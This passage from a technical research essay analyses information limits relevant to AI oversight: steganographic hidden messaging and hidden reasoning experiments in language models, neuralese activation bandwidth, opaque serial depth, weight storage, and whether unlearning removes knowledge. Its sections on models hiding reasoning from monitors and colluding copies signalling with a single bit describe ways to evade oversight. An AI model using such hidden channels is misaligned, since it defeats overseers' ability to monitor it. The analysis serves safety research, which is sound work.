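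They compare their method with one that Anthropic used, which they describe as the only published check for hidden reasoning by a leading AI company as of March 2026. Anthropic trained copies of a base model on another model's reasoning, some on the original text and some on paraphrases, and compared their performance. This test would miss a hidden code that survives paraphrasing, and a paraphrase that drops a legitimate step could create a performance difference even without a hidden code. The steganographic gap avoids both problems, but it requires a trusted sentinel that is about as capable as the receiver.

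### Capacity is not ability

Both the entropy ceiling and its paraphrased version describe the text, and a model may be unable to use the room. Schulz and colleagues tested what models can do with it. They distinguish three skills:

- hidden messaging, in which the model conceals values that it has been given;
- encoded reasoning, in which it reasons in an illegible form without trying to look innocent;
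- hidden reasoning, in which it works something out step by step inside text that appears to be about another subject.

The researchers tried to bring out each skill in three ways: giving models instructions and examples, reinforcement learning (rewarding good attempts), and supervised fine-tuning (training on finished examples). Models learned messaging and encoded reasoning with all three methods, but on most tasks they learned hidden reasoning only through fine-tuning. When models did learn hidden reasoning, they needed 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps as for messaging, and several models did not learn it within the training budget.

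One of the reinforcement learning experiments separates the text's capacity from the model's ability especially clearly. The model had to keep track of a yes/no value through five updates, so it needed to hide only 5 bits. When it was given the five values, it learned to pass them on almost perfectly within about 100 training steps. When it had to compute the values itself, its accuracy was still 69% after 760 steps, where guessing gives 50%. The kind of text and the way of hiding were the same in both cases, so the text had enough room for the 5 bits and the model had learned to hide them there, but it could not also do the computation.

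Schulz and colleagues suspect that the model has to do too much at once. For each piece of hidden reasoning, it must read its earlier hidden value, update it, hide the new one and write sensible text about the other subject. They didn't design their experiments to test this hypothesis.

The one exception was when the visible task called for many arbitrary choices. Models then learned hidden reasoning under all three methods, though GPT-5.5 was the only one of nine models to learn it from instructions and examples alone. It got 92% of the hidden problems right over 24 updates, compared with 46% when it had to answer without writing anything down. When the researchers altered one hidden value in the trained models' output, most of the models carried the error forward, which is good evidence that they were using the hidden text to reason. Ordinary work by AI agents also involves many arbitrary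 choices, and Schulz and colleagues recommend that monitors pay particular attention to these choices.

These results are reassuring about the models tested, but that may not last long. The failures are informative because the hidden problems were much simpler than planning something harmful and the models received explicit help. But only small and mid-sized models were trained with reinforcement learning, while the strongest models got only instructions and examples. Size seemed to help. In a version of the exceptional task that rewarded only the final answer, a model with 35 billion weights stayed at chance, while one with 397 billion reached 100% within 30 steps.

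### What a large or a small ceiling implies

A ceiling of hundreds of bits per page does not show that models hide their reasoning. Any varied text has such a ceiling, including text by models that hide nothing, and the five-bit experiment shows that a model can fail to hide information even when the text has more than enough capacity. Evidence of hidden reasoning has to come from the model's behaviour, for instance from a steganographic gap or from success on problems that the model can't solve without writing. AISI lists a related open problem, which is how an overseer could turn a weak sign of steganography into stronger evidence without making many false accusations.

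A small ceiling doesn't show that a system is safe either, because the risk also depends on how many bits the harm requires. At 12 bits per paraphrased text, leaking a 128-bit encryption key takes at least 11 texts, so the ceiling gives real protection there, at least for a while. But two copies of a model that already share a plan need only one bit to signal whether to start. A text with room for 12 bits could repeat that signal several times in case some of it gets lost.

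Small rates also add up. An agent that writes 10 megabytes of text at 3 bits per kilobyte could pass on 30,000 bits. Even the cap of 0.028 bits per message allows a full bit to leak after about 36 messages about the same private fact. A limit on text also doesn't cover the model's activations, which carry far more information between tokens. A safety argument based on a small ceiling would therefore need to show that the total across every channel the receiver can read, over the system's whole period of use, is less than the harmful act requires. Almost no useful channel meets that condition when the act requires only one bit.

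## How much more an activation vector can carry than a token

Limits on hidden messages in text protect an overseer only while the model has to reason in text. A model could instead feed its activation vectors back into itself, an approach often called neuralese. *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI development published in April 2025, describes this as "potentially transmitting over 1,000 times more information" than tokens do.

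The comparison between a vector and a token concerns information that has to get from higher layers back to lower ones. A token's vector passes up through the layers, and each layer can also read the vectors from earlier tokens at lower layers. Information therefore already moves from token to token in full vectors, but it can't move down that way. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains that a result that first appears in the top layer can return to the bottom only through the token the model writes. If the token doesn't convey the result, the lower layers have to compute it again or do without it.

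### Raw capacity

A vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can carry at most 65,536 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 128,256, the size that Meta's Llama 3 models use, can carry at most log₂(128,256), or about 17 bits. The vector's limit is about 3,900 times the token's.

*AI 2027* uses a vocabulary of 100,000, which gives 16.6 bits per token, close to the size of one number in the vector. The ratio of vector bits to token bits is therefore roughly the number of entries in the vector. Any model with more than about 1,040 entries per vector passes the thousandfold mark, and the largest Llama 3 model has 16,384, which gives a ratio of more than 15,000.

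*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* repeats the calculation to measure how much information text loses. The post *Revisiting the ideas for non-neuralese architectures* goes further and describes a model learning "thousands of tokens of information from a single pass".

### Noise, precision and the reader

Sixteen bits per number would be usable only if the rest of the network could tell all 65,536 possible values apart. With random noise, Shannon's formula for the capacity of a single number is

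C = ½ log₂(1 + S)

where S is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. (This assumes bell-shaped noise and a limit on the signal's power.) If the noise is 1% as large as the signal, S is 10,000 and each number carries 6.6 bits, or about 27,000 for the vector. At 10% noise the vector carries about 13,600 bits, and when noise and signal are equally strong it carries 2,048.

Noise of 1% is realistic. Wang and colleagues ran the same text through a model twice, once token by token and once all at once, and rounding alone made the stored numbers differ by about 1%. They also added random noise to the vectors during training so that the model would tolerate small deviations, which means it can't rely on the numbers' last digits.

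How much an activation vector can carry depends as much on the model reading it as on the noise. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) calculates capacity as the number of effective dimensions times log₂ B, where B is the number of levels the model can distinguish in each. With four levels per dimension, a vector with 100 effective dimensions carries 200 bits, about 12 times as many as a token. A vector with eight carries 16 bits, slightly fewer than a token.

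A bottleneck anywhere in the network also lowers the upper bound on how much information a later vector can carry from before it. *ResBM* (2026) describes a network that shrinks each vector before sending it to the next group of machines and expands it again on arrival. If such a network shrank 4,096 numbers to 64, at 16 bits each, the expanded vector would again have 65,536 raw bits, but by the data processing inequality it could carry at most 1,024 bits of information about the original vector.

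The same inequality limits how much a vector can carry about a prompt. The model's weights are fixed, so apart from random sampling, everything it computes is a function of the prompt. If a question has 200 tokens with 2 bits of entropy each, no vector computed from it can carry more than 400 bits about it on average. The text records the random choices made in sampling, so Wang and colleagues could recompute their model's internal state from the tokens alone. After three passes over the text, the recomputed state gave the same most likely next token as the original 99.88% of the time. In a design like theirs, which still writes a token at every step, feeding back the vector adds no information beyond what the transcript and the weights contain, but it saves the model from repeating computation, which can be very useful.

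### How much text fits into one vector

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much text a model can recover from a single vector. They froze the model's weights and put one adjustable vector where the first token would go. For each text, they optimized the vector until the model could predict the text from it. They counted a text length as a success if the model predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly, given the correct preceding text.

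For Llama-3.1-8B, a vector with 4,096 entries held up to 1,568 tokens of prose. The result was the same for old books and for fan fiction published after the model's release, so memorization doesn't explain it. For random words, the maximum was 792 tokens.

A language model can predict part of any prose without the vector, so Kuratov and colleagues also measured how many bits of surprisal the vector removed. The average was 4,866 bits for old books, 4,769 for fan fiction and 4,541 for random words. These similar figures suggest that the vector's limit is a roughly fixed number of bits, whatever the text, equal to about 7% of its raw capacity.

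The usable share of the raw capacity depends on the model. Llama-3.2-1B and the older Pythia-1.4B have vectors of the same size, but Llama extracted 2,120 bits and Pythia only 793.

Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found in *Progressive Cramming* that the errors allowed by the 99% standard tend to fall on the first two tokens. An early error ruins the rest of the text when the model has to continue from its own output. Under that condition, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced only 40% of the text on average at 1,568 tokens. They instead added tokens one at a time and required perfect reproduction at every length. One vector then carried an average of 1,438 tokens and 4,391 bits, or 1,697 tokens and 4,814 bits with a change to the optimization. So the original estimate holds up well under a stricter test.

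The vector was much less useful for anything else. When Tarasov and colleagues put a packed vector in front of ordinary multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell moderately, even when the original text was present. When the model had to write its answers, it lost almost all of its ability. They conclude that the vector steers the model into reciting a text but doesn't give it content it can use flexibly.

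Reading the text out of a vector also takes about one pass through the network per token. In *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) tested how much text a model can recover in a single pass. One vector failed even on two-token texts, so they used two. With two, Llama-3.1-8B recovered up to 724 tokens of prose or 512 of random words. For prose, a single pass typically recovered about half as much information as generating the text token by token.

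In all these experiments, an outside optimizer found the vector, often after thousands of attempts. Networks trained to turn text into vectors do far worse. According to Kuratov and colleagues, they can rarely compress more than about ten tokens into a vector without loss.

### The thousandfold claim

The ratio also depends on how many bits one counts per token. 4,866 bits spread over 1,568 tokens is an average of 3.1 bits per token, far below the maximum of 17.

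| Vector of 4,096 numbers | Bits | Compared with a token's maximum (17 bits) | Compared with an ordinary token (3.1 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw capacity | 65,536 | 3,900 times | 21,000 times |
| Optimized for one text | 4,866 | 290 times | 1,570 times |
| Written by a trained encoder, at ten tokens | 31 | 2 times | 10 times |

The fairest comparisons are between the maximum for each, or between ordinary use of each. The most information anyone has packed into a vector is about 290 times the maximum a token can hold. In ordinary use, a vector from a trained encoder holds about ten times as much information as a token.

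*AI 2027* says "potentially" when it makes the thousandfold claim, and as a claim about raw capacity it is within the bound. But the bound doesn't show that a model would actually pass that much information to itself, and it doesn't support the stronger version about thousands of tokens from a single pass either. A usable ratio above 1,000 is still possible. The experiments fit 4,866 bits into a vector but don't prove an upper limit, and a better optimizer or a model trained for the purpose might fit more.

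Much of the lost information may also not be worth keeping. *13 Arguments* raises the possibility that tokens divide the space of vectors along the distinctions that matter, and that discrete units make errors easier to correct.

Wang and colleagues tested the wider channel by training billion-weight models that still write tokens but also feed the whole top-layer vector back to the bottom. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, their best model scored 73.1% after fine-tuning, compared with 68.4% for a standard model trained on the same 400 billion tokens and 70.1% for one trained on a trillion. Overall, they estimate that the feedback helps roughly as much as training on 1.5 times as much text. The gain is real but modest for a channel with thousands of times the raw capacity. However, the models are small and learned to use the feedback only late in training.

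Removing the written steps altogether has been harder. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, 2026) reports that earlier methods that did this performed worse than written reasoning in models with more than a billion weights, and that the gap widened as models grew. The paper introduces a method meant to close the gap at 3 billion weights.

### Why the number of steps matters too

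Suppose a model has to square a 300-digit number, keep the remainder after dividing by another 300-digit number, and repeat this 1,000 times. Each round needs the previous result, and nobody knows a general shortcut that works without factoring the divisor. If the model has enough layers for only ten rounds per pass, it can't finish in one pass, however wide its vectors are. It has to save the intermediate result and start again from the bottom layer 99 times. Bandwidth determines how many tokens or vectors each save needs. The result has about 1,000 bits, which takes at least 59 tokens but might fit into one vector.

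In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) turn this into a measure called opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through something people can read, such as a written token. They count adding two numbers as one step and adding n numbers as log₂ n steps, because pairs can be added at the same time. For Google's Gemma 3 models at full context length, they calculate upper bounds of 4,490 steps for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest. A more efficient arrangement of the same computation might need fewer.

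Feeding vectors back lengthens the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through a written token. In a standard model, a written token interrupts the chain after each pass through the layers, while a fed-back vector continues it. With 100 layers and 1,000 tokens, the longest unwritten chain grows from 100 layers to 100,000. Wang and colleagues say that their design adds no depth, which is true of the total, because writing T tokens with L layers takes on the order of T × L steps either way.

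Depth may explain some of the benefit of feedback better than bandwidth does. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) cites an experiment with two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born. Models sometimes found the first answer too late for the remaining layers to complete the second step. Moving the vector from the late layer back to an earlier one corrected up to 66% of those failures. A director's name fits into a few tokens, so the main limit in such a case was the number of remaining layers rather than how much information a token can carry.

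### What models do without writing

Researchers test how far models get in practice by making them answer immediately. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, ryan_greenblatt does this with easy maths problems and expresses the result as a time horizon, which is how long a person would need for problems that the model solves half the time. The unit is easy to grasp, but it measures neither bits nor sequential steps. A model that tries many possibilities in parallel may need few steps for a problem that takes a person several minutes, so a longer horizon doesn't imply a deeper network.

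*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since overtaken, solved 45% of a set of fairly easy competition problems when it had to answer at once and 51% when meaningless filler such as "1 2 3" came before the answer. The filler is the same for every problem, so it carries zero bits about the solution. It gives the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, but it doesn't lengthen the longest chain of computation. Models from before 2024 couldn't make use of filler, so the amount of unwritten work a model can do may grow while both bandwidth and depth stay the same.

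So far, depth has grown slowly. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that it mostly follows the number of layers in models with public weights. They also quote the response of OpenAI's chief scientist to concerns about the company's Astra model, which was that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They expect depth to keep growing slowly in standard designs, but not if developers adopt vector feedback.

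They want developers to report the figure. Anyone who knows the design, the training recipe and the intended use can calculate it before training starts. To make this early calculation possible, they count a token as readable if the model first learned it from human material and nobody has since repurposed it to encode something else. Ordinary later training doesn't change the count, even if it makes the written reasoning illegible.

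## How much information a model's weights can store

The information that training stores in a model's weights is available in every conversation, unlike an activation vector, which the model uses only for the text it is processing. Whether the model can contain copies of its training data depends on how much information its weights can store.

Numerical precision sets a hard limit on how much a model's weights can store. A 16-bit weight can hold at most 16 bits, so 8 billion of them can hold at most 128 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes. This limit applies only to data that the designers could not build in beforehand. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) point out in *Physics of Language Models* that a program could contain a known data set and need no trained weights. Trained models store much less than this limit, and researchers have to measure the actual amount.

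### Counting bits with random strings

A model can predict a sentence because it has stored that sentence or because it knows the language. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues removed the second possibility by training models on random strings, where knowing one string doesn't help to predict another. Each string had 64 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so the surprisal was 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string.

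After training, a string's surprisal under the model is the number of bits needed to describe it to someone who has the model. If the model gives each correct token in a 64-token string a probability of one half, the description takes 64 bits instead of 704, and the other 640 must be in the weights. Morris and colleagues added up these reductions over the training set, then repeated the experiment with larger sets until the total stopped rising.

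The plateau was roughly proportional to the number of parameters (weights). It averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, usually summarized as about 3.6. Individual 16-bit models ranged from 2.9 to 3.9. Doubling the precision raised the average by only 9%, so most of the extra digits stored no information.

A plateau shows what one training procedure achieved, so it is closer to a construction than a converse. Morris and colleagues say that they measure only a lower bound on capacity, because training may not find the best weights. Elsewhere they call the result "a clear upper-bound in model capacity", but their method can't establish an upper bound.

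### Separating memorization from generalization

A model trained on real text may correctly continue "2 to the power of 100 is" because it can multiply, not because it memorized the answer. Morris and colleagues therefore compare the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language. They count as memorized only the bits that the trained model saves relative to the reference model when encoding a passage. If a passage takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 150 with the trained model, the trained model has memorized 50 bits of it. If it takes 220 bits with the trained model, the count is zero.

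The measured amount of memorization depends on the reference. If the reference is weak, some of the model's ordinary skill is counted as memorization. In the experiments on text, the reference was a larger model whose training data included the same passages, so it may have memorized some of them too, which would make the measured amount too low.

As the amount of training text grew, memorization rose until the model was full, then fell as the model began to generalize. Morris and colleagues suggest that a full model has to share information between examples. That can't be the only route to generalization, because *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) found that some small models trained on division in modular arithmetic generalized at once, even though they had room to memorize every answer.

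### Why the measurements disagree

Allen-Zhu and Li measured storage using facts instead of random strings. They generated biographies of fictional people with random birth dates, birth cities, universities, majors, employers and genders, which come to 47.6 bits per person without the name. They counted surprisal only on the facts, not the phrasing around them. Models of several designs stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter when each appeared 100 times.

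When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 if each fact appeared 100 times in training. Putting a special token in front of the useful texts reduced the loss to a factor of 2. Allen-Zhu and Li write that language models "can and only can" store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Their results show how much their training achieved, which doesn't establish the upper limit that "only" implies.

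Song and Ye found just 0.785 bits per parameter on random labels. Their models had only about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters, and each example had one label worth 6.8 bits. Song and Ye trained the models with heavy weight decay, which shrinks the weights, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Both tend to discourage memorization. Confidently wrong predictions also lowered the total. They didn't test how much each choice contributed to the low figure, and they say it is not an upper bound. They needed it only to put models of different sizes on a common scale.

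*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) applied the random-string method to LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that people train on top of a frozen model and often share separately. On a small model, the adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 when all of the model's weights were trainable. An adapter with about 37,000 parameters stored 3.06 bits per parameter in the layers that process each token separately, but only 2.03 in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. Stopping after 16,000 training steps instead of 256,000 lowered the measured capacity by 14 to 34%.

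Tan and colleagues found that an adapter on a frozen network with random weights stored 0.71 bits per parameter. The network's output scale was so small that it could never give any token a probability above about 2%. When they made that one scale trainable, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, more than on a network trained on real text. This suggests that the small output scale, rather than the network's lack of useful learning, had limited storage.

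| What the model stored | Bits per trainable parameter |
|---|---|
| Random strings, all weights trainable | 3.5 to 4.0 |
| Random strings, LoRA adapters on a small model | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Biographical facts, 1,000 appearances each | 2 |
| Biographical facts, 100 appearances each | 1 |
| Random labels, tiny models with heavy weight decay | 0.8 |

Each of these numbers depends on the kind of data, the training procedure and the definition of what counts as stored.

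### An exponential claim

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) report in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that the number of facts a model can memorize grows exponentially with its width (the number of entries in its activation vectors). They suggest that language models may be able to store substantially more knowledge than earlier measurements indicated.

In the largest test by Basareh and colleagues, a one-layer model with a width of 19 memorized 49,920 random facts. Each answer was one of 16,640 entities, which takes about 14 bits to specify, so the facts came to about 700,000 bits. The paper's main parameter count follows a common convention and excludes the embedding table, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The remaining 4,617 parameters would have to hold about 150 bits each. No 16-bit or 32-bit number can hold that much, so the claim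 would exceed the bound if it were about those parameters alone.

The table contains another 316,000 parameters. Counting these, the model stored 2.2 bits per parameter, as Basareh and colleagues also report. The table grew with the number of facts because every entity had its own token. In another test, they kept the number of facts at 9,216 and cut the vocabulary from 9,217 tokens to 192. The required width rose from 6 to 45, but both models stored about 2 bits per parameter.

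If the curve fitted by Basareh and colleagues continued to a width of 4,096, the number of facts a one-layer model could memorize would have more than 600 digits, and its table would need nearly as many rows as there were facts. They leave open whether the curve continues that far. Their experiments are consistent with earlier estimates of about 2 bits per parameter and give little reason to expect much more from a model with a fixed vocabulary.

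### What rounding the weights removes

Developers often quantize a finished model, rounding its weights to fewer bits to save memory. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding from 16 bits to 8 had almost no effect on stored facts, even in models that stored the full 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Rounding to 4 bits reduced the stored knowledge to 0.7 bits per parameter.

A 4-bit weight has room for 2 bits of knowledge, so the ceiling did not force the loss at 4 bits. That loss came from the rounding method, and the 2024 tests used only one, so a better method might keep more. At lower precision, the ceiling does force a loss. If a model stored 3.6 bits per parameter, rounding its weights to 2 bits would lose at least 44% of that information, whatever the method. Morris and colleagues mention that models can stay useful at even lower precision, which suggests that much of their usefulness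 doesn't depend on every stored detail.

### The training-set check

Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its weights would hold 28.8 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes), or about 0.002 bits per training token.

A claim that a model with 8 billion parameters stores its entire training set of 15 trillion tokens exceeds the bound. The proof has to use the number of bits in the weights as the limit, because 3.6 bits per parameter is only what training has achieved so far. With 16-bit weights, the limit is 128 billion bits, or 0.009 bits per token. At about 3 bits per token, roughly what Kuratov and colleagues found for prose in a model of this size, the training set contains 45 trillion bits, which is 350 times the limit. Duplicated text lowers the total, but more than 99.7% of the data would have to be duplicates before the rest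 could fit.

The check gives an average, but a model doesn't have to spread its storage evenly. At the same rate, a book of 130,000 tokens takes about 390,000 bits, or 49 kilobytes. The 3.6 gigabytes could hold about 74,000 such books if the weights stored nothing else, and 1% of that space could hold 740. The bound therefore allows a model to store particular books or passages exactly. These take up so little of the total that a model's capacity can't be used to tell whether an attempt to remove a book has worked.

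Repetition makes exact storage more likely. Tan and colleagues planted random eight-digit numbers, each containing 26.4 bits, in the data for an ordinary fine-tuning task and trained an adapter for three passes. The adapter stored 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once in the data and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times. Reinforcement learning on the same data stored none of the numbers, because the model never produced the right one and so never received a reward. Tan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which language models reproduced training examples word for word.

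### Claims that models store a lot, or almost nothing

According to Allen-Zhu and Li, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits of knowledge, more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain together. They estimate that these sources total 20.5 billion words, so the claim implies that the texts contain less than about 0.7 bits of knowledge per word. That is within the bound, but they present the comparison with these texts as a belief, not a measurement.

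The claim also covers only facts, not the wording of the texts. Storing the texts word for word would take about 9 bits per parameter, even at 3 bits per word. That is below the ceiling for 16-bit weights, but more than twice the highest capacity achieved in these experiments.

Morris and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of training passages and checked whether the models continued them exactly. With large training sets, the models did so no more often than for passages they had never seen, and the researchers attribute all the remaining successes to generalization. This conclusion fits their data, from which they had carefully removed duplicates. But the result does not show the same for a model trained on text that repeats famous passages hundreds of times, since those are the passages it is most likely to have stored.

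They also predict that membership inference, telling whether a given text was in the training data, will fail for typical modern models. This prediction covers the average text and a simple attack based only on how well the model predicts that text. A bound supports part of it. To recognize 99% of training documents while wrongly flagging only 1% of others, a test needs an average of at least 6.5 bits about each document, by the same calculation as for watermark detectors. If the documents are independent, the information about all of them can't add up to more than the weights hold. At 0.002 bits per token, a 1,000-token document gets about 2 bits, less than the 6.5 the test needs.

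But the hard ceiling would allow 8.5 bits, so the argument works only if the weights hold no more than about 3.6 bits per parameter. The argument also doesn't cover an unusual or often repeated document, which can take up far more than its share of the storage capacity.

### Inferring a model's size from what it knows

AI companies rarely disclose the sizes of their closed models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates these sizes from how many obscure facts the models can reproduce. The method starts from a valid lower bound on the number of weights needed to store a given amount of knowledge.

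However, that bound contributes almost nothing to the estimates in the trillions of parameters, which come from a statistical relationship between test scores and model size. The test has 1,400 questions on matters such as the founding years of institutions and the specialities of little-known researchers. Li puts a founding year at about 9 bits. If every answer carried that much, the whole test would come to about 13,000 bits, which 6,500 parameters could store at 2 bits each.

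Li fitted that relationship to 93 open models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, after removing 89 faulty or ambiguous questions. Accuracy rises by 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, and size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. Li then estimates a closed model's size by finding the size on the fitted line that matches its accuracy. A 5-point increase in accuracy doubles the estimate, so small errors in accuracy produce large errors in estimated size.

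When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 14% of the predictions were off by more than a factor of 3. The method estimated 18 billion parameters for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, and about 490 billion for Nemotron-70B, which has 70 billion. The 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction, so for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, estimated at 4.7 trillion parameters, it runs from 1.5 to 15 trillion. Li warns that the uncertainty is even greater above 1 trillion, where there are only two models to calibrate against.

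This interval leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the scoring rule. The first version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that the code raised negative scores to zero, although the paper said it didn't, and that 131 questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, a figure they didn't trust either. Li replied with estimates ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion under different scoring rules and calibration sets, and conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

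The revised paper no longer penalizes wrong answers. Scoring without the penalty gave 7.6 trillion in Li's reply but gives 4.7 trillion in the revision, which uses a somewhat different set of calibration models and questions. A good fit to open models evidently doesn't determine the estimate for closed ones.

The method also assumes that models answer whenever they can. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, compared with 72.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which by this method would make Sonnet 4 about one twenty-second the size. Refusals probably account for much of the gap, because Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of one set of hard questions and 3.7 Sonnet only 15%. Li therefore treats the estimates for models that often decline as lower bounds.

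Differences in training can distort estimates of a model's size that are based on the facts it knows. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models stored twice as much information in the same number of weights when they saw each fact ten times as often. A developer could make a model look larger than it is by training it more heavily on rare facts, or smaller by filtering them out.

Among open models of equal size, newer ones do not know noticeably more obscure facts than older ones. This more modest result has held up better. In Li's data, accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It would have risen by about 1.3 points a month if factual knowledge had followed the trend that others reported for general benchmarks. Sturb and LawrenceC tried to overturn the corresponding result in the first version with several alternative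 analyses and could not.

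## Whether unlearning removes information or only silences it

Storage capacity can't show whether unlearning has worked, so researchers have to test the unlearned model itself. They use "removed" for two different aims, and what they test for depends on which aim they mean.

### Two aims

One aim of unlearning is a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. This aim comes largely from privacy law, since the EU's data protection regulation gives people a right to have their data erased. Researchers judge the result by comparing it with a model retrained from scratch without that data. The other aim is a model from which nobody can recover information about a subject, such as how to make a biological weapon, whatever the source of that information.

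Matching a model retrained without the deleted data is a different aim from making a model forget what that data taught it, and a model can achieve either one without the other. If a developer retrains a model without one news article, but ten other articles report the same event, the retrained model still knows about the event. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse in image classifiers that were meant to forget half of the training pictures from one class of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. A model retrained without those pictures still recognized about 90% of them, because it had learned the class from the other half. A model that had unlearned them through gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on the data it should forget, misclassified 61% of them. This error rate is higher than retraining produces, and the difference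 could reveal to an observer which pictures someone had asked to delete.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define the removal of information exactly. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could settle from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If θ stands for the trained weights and U for the unlearning process, removal means that

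I(U(θ); Y) = 0

After successful unlearning, the weights would not be predictably different if the true answer had been 1949. If both years were equally likely beforehand, a model that knows the date holds 1 bit of information about it, and unlearning has to reduce that to zero.

### What a silent output proves

The easiest test is to ask the model. For a given prompt, the network computes its hidden states (the activation vectors inside it) from the weights, and its output from the hidden states. By the data processing inequality, for a sensitive answer S,

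I(S; output) ≤ I(S; hidden states) ≤ I(S; weights)

If the output reveals 2 bits about the answer, the hidden states and the weights must hold at least 2 bits. When the output reveals nothing, the inequality gives a lower bound of zero, so it can't show whether they still hold information about the answer.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, try to measure this gap with two bounds. They look at one direction in the space of hidden states. Let μ be the average position along that direction for a given answer S, and let τ² be the variance of the bell-shaped noise around it. Let ε be the sensitivity of the output layer, meaning the most that any token's score changes when the hidden state moves one unit in that direction. (A change that all scores share doesn't count, because it leaves the probabilities as they were.) Then, in natural units,

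I(S; hidden state) ≥ ½ ln(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

I(S; output | context) ≤ ε² × Var(μ)

The entropy power N(μ) equals the variance of μ if μ follows a bell curve and is smaller otherwise. If μ follows a bell curve with variance 15 and the noise variance is 1, the hidden state holds at least 2 bits of information about the answer. With an ε of 0.01, the output reveals at most 0.002 bits. A developer could therefore silence the output by changing only the last layer.

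These bounds prove less than they seem to. Entropy power is zero for any quantity with a finite number of possible values, so for an answer such as a year, the first bound shows only that the hidden state holds at least zero bits of information about it. Also, the second bound assumes the context is known, but the first doesn't, so the first may count information that comes from the prompt itself. For example, in any model, a prompt that mentions Paris carries information about an answer that concerns France. The main conclusion still holds because it depends only on the data processing inequality and one example of an output layer that ignores a direction where the answer is stored.

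Reisizadeh and colleagues also looked for such leftovers in practice. For each layer of an unlearned model, they trained a probe, a new output layer that reads that layer's hidden states, on 80% of the questions the model was meant to forget and tested it on the rest. They tried six unlearning methods on three benchmarks, which covered invented authors (TOFU), BBC news (MUSE-News) and hazardous biology (WMDP-Bio). Most methods leaked more through the probes than through the output. For example, when asked in what year the presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, three unlearned models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but probes near the last layer of each model gave the right year, 2005.

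The probes may overstate the leak because they are trained on other forgotten answers. TOFU has about 20 questions on each author, and if questions on the same author appeared in both the training and test sets, a probe could have learned some facts in training instead of finding them in the model. Some of the hidden information also still reached the output, at low probability. On TOFU, the best unlearned model scored 13 for a single answer but 74 when allowed 64 randomly sampled answers, compared with 27 and 84 for the original model.

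If a probe finds nothing, that doesn't show the information is gone from the weights. Deeb and Roger point out that simple probes fail on models unlearned with RMU, a method that scrambles the hidden states for the subject to be forgotten, yet people have extracted the information with cleverly written prompts.

### Relearning as bookkeeping

Retraining can reveal information in the weights that neither prompts nor probes reach. If an examiner retrains the model on the forgotten facts to see how fast they return, the retraining data contains the answers, and nobody can tell what speed would suggest that the facts were still in the weights. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by splitting the forgotten facts into two groups, T and V. The developer makes the model unlearn both, and an examiner then retrains it on T and tests it only on V.

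The retrained model is a function of the unlearned weights, T and some random choices, so

I(V; retrained model) ≤ I(V; T) + I(V; unlearned weights | T)

The facts in V can come back from only two places, the retraining data and the weights. If T says nothing about V, the first term is zero and everything that returns was still in the weights. (The second term includes information that the weights hold in a form that only T makes readable, as a key does with an encrypted file.)

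An exact form of Fano's inequality converts test scores into bits. For M equally likely answers and an error rate p,

I ≥ log₂ M − h(p) − p × log₂(M − 1)

On four-choice questions, a score of 25% requires no information, 55% requires at least 0.29 bits per question, and 90% requires at least 1.37 of the possible 2 bits.

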